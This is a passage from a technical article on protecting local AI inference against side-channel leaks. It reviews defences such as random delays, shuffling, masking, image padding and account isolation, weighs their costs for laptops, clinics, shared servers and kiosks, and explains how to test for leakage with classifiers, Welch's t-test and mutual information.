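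Averaging weakens this defence. Suppose two possible values of a secret number change the signal by different amounts, with a gap of δ, and each recording contains random noise of size σ. A random delay spreads the operation over $D$ equally likely moments. If an observer averages $n$ recordings at one fixed moment, the gap shrinks to δ/D and the noise to σ/√n, so the ratio between them is

$$\frac{\delta\sqrt{n}}{D\sigma}.$$

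The delay shrinks the gap but never closes it, and the observer can restore the original ratio by collecting $D^2$ times as many recordings. The observer does better by adding up all $D$ moments before averaging, because the total always includes the operation. If 1,000 recordings are enough without delays, the numbers needed with ten possible moments are as follows.

| What the observer does | Recordings needed |
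|---|---|
| Averages at one fixed moment | 100,000 |
| Adds up all ten moments, then averages | 10,000 |
| Realigns the recordings perfectly, then averages | 1,000 |

Horvath and colleagues used the second approach on an NVIDIA Jetson board, where the GPU's scheduling shifted the timing of operations slightly from run to run. Averaging over three to five clock cycles made the leak clearer.

Realignment is the more serious threat. In *Double Strike*, Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues (2026) studied a defence that randomly skips unimportant multiplications, which shifts the later ones in time. Skipped and completed multiplications left different shapes in the power recording, so the researchers could tell them apart and realign the completed ones. On a small network running on a microcontroller, they recovered 96% of the important weights they targeted. They tested their own version of the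 defence because its inventors had not released theirs, but they argue that the weakness lies in the design.

Weights stay the same from one run to the next, so an attacker can record them repeatedly. A private answer may appear only once, so delays should protect text better than weights. However, the final projection multiplies each number in the hidden state by an entry from each of the 128,256 vocabulary rows, so a single recording gives an attacker many chances to measure the same number. Nobody seems to have tested whether delays would stop the Raspberry Pi attack.

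### Shuffling the order of operations

Shuffling performs the same multiplications in a new random order each time. The sum is the same, apart from small rounding differences, but an observer no longer knows when each multiplication happened. *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) describes a simple version that starts each layer at a random point. It estimates that shuffling multiplies the number of measurements an attacker needs by $p^2$, where $p$ is the number of possible orders in this version.

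The program must also keep the shuffled order secret. *BlackJack* (2023) showed that an attacker could learn the order from a software shuffle and undo it. According to *Make Shuffling Great Again* (Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues, 2025), the leak came from a division in the usual shuffling algorithm, whose power draw revealed each random choice. Their repaired version uses random numbers to disguise that calculation. It took 4% longer than the old shuffle for a layer of 100 neurons and 0.49% longer for one of 1,000. These percentages exclude the time that shuffling itself adds. The repaired version also needed two extra arrays the size of the largest layer. *BlackJack* moves the shuffle into a dedicated circuit, which added 0.56% to running time and 3.28% to power on a small Arm chip, but an owner can't add a circuit to a finished device.

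Shuffling single multiplications would make language models lose much of their speed, because they run quickly only when the processor handles many multiplications at once and reads memory in order. Alhalawani and colleagues suggest shuffling whole dot products instead, one per vocabulary row, but they did not test the idea. A row in their compressed model takes up roughly 1.7 KB, long enough to read efficiently, so the slowdown might be small. Shuffling rows hides which row the processor is working on, but every row uses the same hidden state $h$, so an average over all of them may still reveal something about $h$.

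### Splitting values into random shares

Masking replaces a secret number $x$ with two shares that look random on their own. The program picks a random $r$ and stores

$$x_1 = r, \qquad x_2 = x - r \pmod{M},$$

where $M$ is a fixed limit at which the numbers wrap around to zero. With $M = 16$ and $x = 5$, a random choice of 12 gives the shares 12 and 9, which add up to 21, or 5 after wrapping. Next time the shares might be 3 and 2. Averaging measurements of one share reveals nothing about $x$, however many there are, because the share is equally likely to take any value.

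An observer can still combine measurements of both shares, but this second-order attack usually needs many more recordings because the noise in the two measurements compounds. Shuffling makes the attack even harder, which is why *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* combines it with masking.

Most masked neural networks so far have been small hardware designs, several with weights limited to two values. *MaskedNet* (2019) protected part of a network and increased the running time from 3,192 to 7,248 clock cycles. *BoMaNet* (2020) masked a whole network with only 3.5% more delay, but the circuit needed 5.9 times the area. (Puškáč and colleagues give the delay as 3.5 times, apparently by mistake.) A later design used arithmetic better suited to masking and passed a leakage test with up to a million recordings, but Puškáč and colleagues report that other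 researchers broke it through power leakage caused by heat.

Nobody seems to have published a masked language model. Multiplication by a matrix is the easy part, since

$$Wh = Wh_1 + Wh_2 \pmod{M},$$

and the program can process the two shares separately. In the small Meta model, the final projection holds 263 million of 1.24 billion weights, so doubling its arithmetic would seem to add about 21% to the work per token. The real cost would probably be much higher. llama.cpp uses fast instructions for 8-bit numbers, but the shares must be wide enough to hold the final sum, which needs about 25 bits. Adding the shares back together would also expose the scores, and the highest score identifies the token. The program would therefore have to find it without unmasking the list, and the layers that produce $h$ would need protection too.

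Most of these methods don't work on fixed accelerators, whose owners can't change the order or form of the arithmetic. In *No TPU Left Behind*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) present an alternative for Google's Edge TPU, in which they train several versions of each protected layer and select one at random for every input. On an image classifier with three versions of its first two layers, accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points and the time per image rose from 19.5 to 62.0 ms. The method protects the model's weights but not its inputs. In a smaller network, it lowered the second layer's leakage score from 312 to 101, but the score of the first layer, which handles the user's data directly, fell only from 155 to 152.

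## Choosing, combining and testing the measures

Few owners need every measure. The choice depends on what has to stay private and who could observe it. The table assumes a dense model. The shape, content and text columns cover what a co-located process could learn without administrator rights, and the emissions column covers text that a person could recover with a probe. "Removed" means a correct implementation eliminates the signal researchers have used so far. "Reduced" means the observer learns less or has to work harder.

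| Measure | Input shape | Content type | Token text | Physical emissions | Main cost | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pad images to the largest grid | Removed | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Up to 126% more time for a portrait image | Application developer |
| Shrink images to one size | Removed | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Lost detail | Application developer |
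| Restrict performance counters | Unaffected | Removed | Unaffected | Unaffected | Less convenient profiling | Operating-system vendor, operator |
| Scan the whole detokenization table | Unaffected | Unaffected | Reduced | Unaffected | Under 1% of speed | Application developer |
| Hide lookups in every token table | Unaffected | Unaffected | Removed | Unaffected | About 5% more time in one test, extra memory | Application developer |
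| Separate account, with model file and library closed to others | Unaffected | Reduced | Reduced | Unaffected | Some convenience | Operator |
| Key for the local server | Unaffected | Unaffected | Reduced | Unaffected | Negligible | Application developer, operator |
| Keep other programs off the model's cores | Unaffected | Unaffected | Reduced | Unaffected | Perhaps 10% of decoding speed | Operator |
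| Partition the last-level cache | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Little speed, but few chips support it | Chip maker, operator |
| Locked or shielded case | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Reduced | Parts, cooling, harder repairs | Operator |
| Shuffle or mask the arithmetic | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Reduced | Unknown for language models | Application developer, chip maker |
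| Dedicated machine | Removed | Removed | Removed | Unaffected | A second computer | Operator |

Cache partitioning scores badly because the published attacks on token text use shared memory pages or the first-level cache. That could change, since researchers at Wuhan University have investigated ways to measure evictions from the last-level caches of AMD's Zen processors, according to AMD's *Last-Level Cache Attack* (2025).

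### How the measures depend on each other

Padding gives every picture the same number of tiles, but the inference program still looks up each word of the answer at an address that depends on the word. Partitioning the cache doesn't stop another program from reading the model's cache-miss count. Restricting the counters neither stops that program from checking the clock nor hides memory traffic. *Bandwidth Utilization Side-Channel on ML Inference Accelerators* (2021) notes that an unprivileged program on the same chip can observe changes in memory bandwidth without using counters.

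The 2021 work proposes keeping memory traffic constant, which a compiler can plan because it knows a network's memory requests in advance. On three of the networks tested with constant traffic, an attack still found most of the real layer boundaries, but at most 3% of the boundaries it reported were real.

*OTRO* (2026) uses oblivious RAM to hide table lookups in tokenization and detokenization. It does not hide processing time or input length, and does not address differences in instruction timing. Hiding both the words and the length of a prompt therefore also requires padding.

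Some measures work only if another is already in place. On a shared machine, running the model under a separate account should come first, because a hostile program that shares the model's account can usually read the server's key, open the model file and copy the label that core scheduling relies on.

Whether a table scan prevents leaks depends partly on the compiler. AMD's guidance on timing and power side channels (2026) warns that optimization can remove protections from the finished program, and suggests turning it off for critical code. That would probably make a scan much slower, which matters little for a 4 MB text table but a great deal for 525 MB of embeddings. AMD's example of a safe comparison function doesn't initialize its result variable, so the function can return the wrong answer. Developers need to test protected code for correctness as well as for leaks.

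The processor matters too, because some instructions can take longer for some values than for others. Arranz-Olmos et al. (2025) describe modes on Arm and Intel processors that guarantee data-independent timing for certain instructions. Software has to switch these modes on by setting a flag in a processor register. RISC-V, an open processor design, has extensions that provide a similar guarantee.

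### A personal laptop

The likely observer is a program the owner installed, such as a game or an editor plug-in, running under her account. On most desktop systems, such a program can already open her files, so confining it to a sandbox or a separate account protects her more than any change to the model.

Next, she can run the server under its own account, require a key, close the model file to other accounts and check that an ordinary program can't read the counters. These measures take an hour to set up and hardly slow anything. Scanning the text table would also be worthwhile, but she has to wait for a developer to build it into the engine. Turning off SMT slows the system more, and padding images slows it the most.

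She needs padding to hide the shape of her images, but even with it, a hostile program can tell when she uses the model and roughly how long the answers are.

She bears both the delay and the risk, so she should be free to choose speed for most work. But if she turns on a protection only for private matters, an observer who notices the change learns which matters are private. On Linux, any program can read whether SMT is on. Suppose 10% of her conversations are private and she turns SMT off only for those. An observer who sees it off then knows that the conversation is private. If she also turns it off for half of her ordinary conversations, the probability falls to

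$$\frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.90} \approx 18\%.$$

It is simpler to leave SMT off for whole evenings, whatever she is doing.

### A clinic workstation

A clinic might use a vision-language model to read letters and scans. The observer could be malware or a program that another member of staff installed, and it can average its measurements over hundreds of pictures.

Hadad and Guri describe a clinic whose patient records are portrait pages and whose X-rays are square or landscape. An observer could pick out the square X-rays from their processing time alone, without counters. Landscape X-rays would be harder to spot, because an image twice as wide as it is tall gets as many tiles as a portrait page.

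Restricting the counters and giving the model its own account again give the most protection for the effort. Padding comes next, and whether the extra time matters depends on when the job runs. If the clinic processes 200 portrait pages and 60 square scans a day, at the speeds Hadad and Guri measured on one Intel core, the job takes 4.6 hours without padding and 8.0 hours with it. The clinic could run the padded job overnight, but not in a morning while patients wait. A graphics card would shorten both times. Hiding token lookups is also worthwhile, because the answers contain diagnoses.

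Shrinking every image to a small square is a bad choice here, even though it would take less computation than padding. The model could miss a decimal point in a dose in a shrunken image, which could do more harm than the leak.

Even with padding, an observer can count the pictures and see when the clinic processes them. Answer length also leaks unless the software pads the answers.

Patients bear the risk while staff benefit from the speed, so individual staff members shouldn't choose the setting for convenience. The clinic should keep padding on by default and let a clinician bypass it when a delay could harm someone. Each bypass may reveal that a case is urgent, which is acceptable if bypasses are rare.

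### An on-site server shared by several users

On an office server, the observer may be a colleague with a legitimate login. Users who can send prompts but can't run programs on the server have no direct way to measure its caches. This restriction has no drawback if nobody needs to run programs there, so it should come first, together with a separate key and request limit for each user.

Users can still time their own requests. This is risky because many servers save the key-value cache for the beginning of a prompt, so the next prompt that begins the same way starts faster. *Detokenization Leaks* cites attacks that exploit this reuse to infer other people's prompts. For example, a user who submits a guess at how a colleague's letter begins can tell that the guess was right if the response starts quickly. The server should therefore keep each user's cache separate. It can still share the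 cache for standard instructions that everyone already knows, which preserves much of the speed gain.

Padding the packets comes next, because it takes little bandwidth on a local network. If the server also runs agents or other people's containers, the administrator should reserve cores for the model and give it private copies of its libraries. If the server's processor supports cache partitioning, the administrator can also partition the cache.

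When a clinic rents its server, the company that runs the server is another observer. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* describes how a malicious hypervisor could use the cache-allocation and monitoring features to attack a protected virtual machine. Partitioning therefore does not protect against an observer who controls the partitions.

Response times still reveal how busy the server is, because one user's request slows down another's. Hiding this would require giving each user fixed time slots, which waste capacity whenever a user has no request to run.

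Users can safely choose speed over protection when only their own data is at risk, for example by turning off padding for their own images. Settings for SMT, performance counters and shared caches affect everyone on the machine, so only the administrator should change them.

### An unattended camera or kiosk

For these devices, the main concern is an attacker with a physical probe. Many of them run no untrusted software, and on those, measures against co-located programs add little protection.

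The cheapest measure is to process less information. A camera that counts visitors doesn't need a model that describes them, and a kiosk that directs patients to a department doesn't need to repeat their symptoms. The next cheapest is a locked case that keeps probes away from the board, with a switch that stops the model when someone opens the case. Shielding and power filters cost more. Shuffling the order of the arithmetic operations should wait until someone has tested it on a language model.

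A camera that always takes pictures of the same size produces a constant tile count, so it needs no padding. But if the model runs only when something moves, the camera's power draw may still reveal when someone walks past. Running the model continuously hides this. If the model normally works 10% of the time and draws an extra 10 watts while working, running it continuously uses about 79 more kilowatt-hours a year, or about $20 at 25 cents per kilowatt-hour. A battery-powered camera usually can't supply that much extra energy.

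A person who gets a probe close enough may still recover some text. In tests by Alhalawani and colleagues, a classifier trained on 50 sensitive words often assigned high confidence to its predictions for medical words outside that set. The predicted words were wrong, but an observer could still infer from the high confidence that the topic was medical.

Visitors can't inspect the case or judge the risk, so a "faster" button on the screen would not give them an informed choice. The operator has to make that choice before installation and give visitors another option, such as speaking to a member of staff.

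### Setting up a test

A deployment may not behave like the machines in published experiments, so it needs its own test. The tester first chooses a secret, such as whether a picture is a letter or an X-ray, and then an observer. If the observer is a co-located process, the tester records only what such a process could obtain, because the engine's own log would give an unrealistically clean signal.

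The tester records many runs with the measure off and many with it on, trains a classifier on some of them and tests it on the rest. The two kinds of input picture should be presented in random order, since otherwise the classifier might tell them apart by something unrelated, such as the machine being warmer in the afternoon. The test runs should come from a different day and follow a restart, because recordings from one session resemble each other in ways that an observer couldn't count on.

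The runs with the measure off show whether the test works. If the classifier can't distinguish letters from X-rays without protection, its failure with protection is not evidence that the measure works.

The test questions should also match the system's real work. On one laptop, with the same engine and model, the attack in *Detokenization Leaks* reconstructed the opening of 57.5% of general answers and 84.7% of medical ones. The researchers attribute such differences to the more predictable language of specialized text. A clinic that tested its server with everyday questions could seriously underestimate the leak.

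Accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the chance level and the number of test runs. Alhalawani and colleagues trained eight networks directly on their raw recordings, and these identified the right word among 50 in 5% to 7% of cases, compared with 2% by chance. With 18,113 test recordings, the standard error at chance level is about 0.1 percentage points, so even the weakest network was more than 30 standard errors above chance. The researchers describe these results as only slightly better than guessing, but they clearly show a leak. Converting the same recordings into spectrograms (pictures of how strong each frequency is over time) raised accuracy to 97.2%.

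A test with few runs can easily miss a real leak. If a classifier gets 50 out of 100 two-way choices right, its true accuracy could still be as high as 60%. At that accuracy, an observer who takes a majority vote over 61 pictures of the same type would identify the type correctly about 94% of the time.

### Welch's t-test

Training a classifier takes time, and a statistical test can often find a leak sooner. Welch's t-test compares the averages of two groups of measurements, such as the running times for letters and for X-rays:

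$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1^2}{n_1} + \dfrac{s_2^2}{n_2}}}.$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is a group's average, $s$ its standard deviation and $n$ its number of runs. Side-channel researchers usually treat an absolute value above 4.5 as a sign of leakage.

*BarraCUDA* (2023) used the test to find when an edge GPU leaks a model's weights. The researchers changed only the weight they were interested in. To test for leaks of private text, a tester would instead keep the model fixed and change the prompt. AMD recommends dudect, an open-source tool that applies this kind of test to the running time of code. *Owl* (Zhao, Xue and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for detecting side-channel leakage in programs on NVIDIA graphics cards.

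A result below 4.5 may mean only that the test was too short. Suppose that, after padding, portrait images take an average of 111.0 seconds and square ones 111.3, both with a standard deviation of one second.

| Runs per group | t | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.5 | No leak found |
| 450 | 4.5 | At the threshold |
| 1,000 | 6.7 | Leak found |

Reaching the threshold takes 900 runs, or about 28 hours on that machine. The leak is small, since an observer who sees one picture would guess its shape correctly only about 56% of the time. The t-value shows how sure the tester can be that a difference exists, but it is a poor measure of how useful the difference is to an observer.

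Long recordings produce false alarms because the test is repeated at every sample. Alhalawani and colleagues computed the statistic over a window of about 11 million samples. Even if two groups don't differ, roughly seven comparisons in a million exceed 4.5 by chance, which would give about 76 samples here. A few isolated peaks therefore don't prove that a system leaks, and a tester should collect new recordings and count only the peaks that return in the same place. Alhalawani and colleagues had much stronger evidence, because their measurements exceeded the threshold consistently and their classifier then recovered the words.

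The test can also miss a large leak because it compares only averages. Suppose every letter takes 10 seconds, while X-rays take 5 or 15 seconds equally often. Both groups average 10 seconds, so t stays close to zero, yet a single timing always shows whether the picture is a letter or an X-ray. Masked arithmetic raises a similar problem, since neither random share reveals anything on its own but the two together do.

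### Mutual information

Mutual information detects differences of any kind, including those that leave the averages equal. It measures how many bits an observation $O$ reveals about a secret $S$:

$$I(S;O) = \sum_{s,o} p(s,o)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s,o)}{p(s)\,p(o)}.$$

Mutual information is zero only if the two variables are independent. In the example with equal averages, letters and X-rays are equally common and the time identifies each one, so the mutual information is one bit.

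Measuring leakage in bits can also show how much each signal contributes. Hadad and Guri's classifier sorted pictures into four kinds, so a perfect classification would reveal two bits if all four were equally common. Its published success rates correspond to about 1.4 bits. The running time supplied one bit, because it always revealed the picture's shape, and the cache-miss counts supplied about 0.4. Restricting access to the counters on that machine would therefore remove the smaller part of the leak.

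The 1.4 bits are what one simple classifier extracted, and a better one might extract more from the same measurements. Estimates from small samples also tend to be too high, because chance patterns look like information. The tester can check for this by shuffling the labels and repeating the calculation, and any result above zero is an estimate of the error.

Neither test proves that a system is safe, because each covers only one secret and one set of signals. An observer may record other signals or combine recordings in a way the tester didn't try.

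### When to test again

A test result applies only to the software and hardware that produced it. In the laptop tests in *Detokenization Leaks*, switching from llama.cpp to Hugging Face lowered the attack's success rate for the opening of Llama-3's answers from 39.7% to 25.5%. On the desktop, the same switch lowered it only from 44.5% to 43.0%, so nobody could have predicted the laptop result from the desktop one. A new model, driver or processor can change the leakage just as unpredictably, so each change calls for a new test.

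The compiler belongs on the list too. A deep learning compiler merges operations, splits loops into blocks and reorders the work to make a model run faster. *CVS* (Han and colleagues, 2026) studied edge chips on which different programs share memory. It found that compiling the same operation differently could change its pattern of memory traffic, and that this changed how well attacks worked.

A proposed metric, the Confusion Variance Score, rates a compiled model from recordings of shared resources such as memory bandwidth. It uses dynamic time warping, which stretches or squeezes one recording to line it up with another, so that a small delay doesn't count as a real difference. It also considers the general shape of the recordings. Using the score to guide two compilers, TVM and TensorRT, raised the attack's error rate by 24% compared with the default settings and made inference less than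 5% slower.

That is a good trade-off if the protection is real, but the work is still in progress and the size of the gain is unclear. If an attack was wrong 20% of the time, a 24% increase could raise its error rate to 24.8% if the increase is relative, or to 44% if it is in percentage points.

The researchers also report a rank correlation of about −0.94 between the score and the attack's error rate. The correlation is strong, but it should be positive, because a score that measures confusion should rise as the attack makes more errors. Perhaps a low score means better protection, or perhaps the researchers compared the score with the attack's accuracy. A developer has to settle this before using the score, because a compiler that optimizes in the wrong direction would select the leakiest version. The exact value, −0.9394, is possible with only ten compiled versions, which would be a small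 sample for a general rule, though a larger sample could also produce it.

If the score proves reliable, its best use would be to narrow down many compiled versions quickly. The developer would then run the full classifier test on the version that ships.

### Who should be responsible

Hadad and Guri want side-channel testing to become a mandatory, device-specific security benchmark for dedicated edge AI hardware. Chip vendors place much of the responsibility on software. In May 2026, AMD responded to the attack by Hornetz and colleagues on Intel's protected virtual machines by saying that such techniques fall outside the threats its own equivalent is meant to stop. It advised developers to use constant-time algorithms and avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets, as it had in its bulletin on last-level caches.

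Intel uses softer wording. Its *Security Best Practices and Guidance* calls security "a shared concern", and its *Security Best Practices for Side Channel Resistance* tells developers to choose reputable libraries and keep them updated.

The vendors have a good case that developers should protect token tables in software. A processor has no way to identify which data is private, and making every memory access take the same time would slow down all software. The developer knows which table holds the words and can scan it with little overhead.

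Intel's and AMD's advice fits other leaks poorly because it comes from cryptography. Intel's *Guidelines for Mitigating Timing Side Channels Against Cryptographic Implementations* define a secret as any data that others should not see, which includes a prompt. But while a developer protecting a cryptographic key can use a library that specialists have hardened for years, there seems to be no equivalent for running language models. AMD's *IOLeak*, a bulletin on leaks through processor frequency, recommends masking, hiding or changing keys regularly. Changing the secret isn't an option when a prompt contains a fact such as a patient's diagnosis.

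Chip makers can also close some leaks. AMD's *SNPeek* says that its Zen 5 processors have features that address leakage from protected virtual machines through performance counters. Only the manufacturer can guarantee that particular instructions take the same time whatever data they process.

The benchmark proposal also has weaknesses. Hadad and Guri tested two desktop processors and no dedicated edge device, so their prediction that small devices leak more remains untested. Han and colleagues found that the compiler can change the leak, so a score for the chip alone could mislead buyers. Testing every combination of five models, four engines and six driver versions would take 140 days on one board, at 28 hours for each of the 120 combinations.

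A more practical benchmark would test a few common combinations of model, engine, compiler and driver, and name the combination in each result. It would report the attack's accuracy next to chance for each secret, and publish the recordings so that others could try better classifiers. A single pass mark would be less useful, since a device could pass by using a fixed image size while still leaking every word of its answers.

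Operating-system vendors would still have to keep counters closed by default, and operators would still have to manage accounts, locks and retesting. The case for making the benchmark compulsory is strongest for sealed devices and closed accelerators. Their owners can't change the code that runs on them, so they can't act on advice to write better software, and a published measurement may be the only protection they can get before buying.
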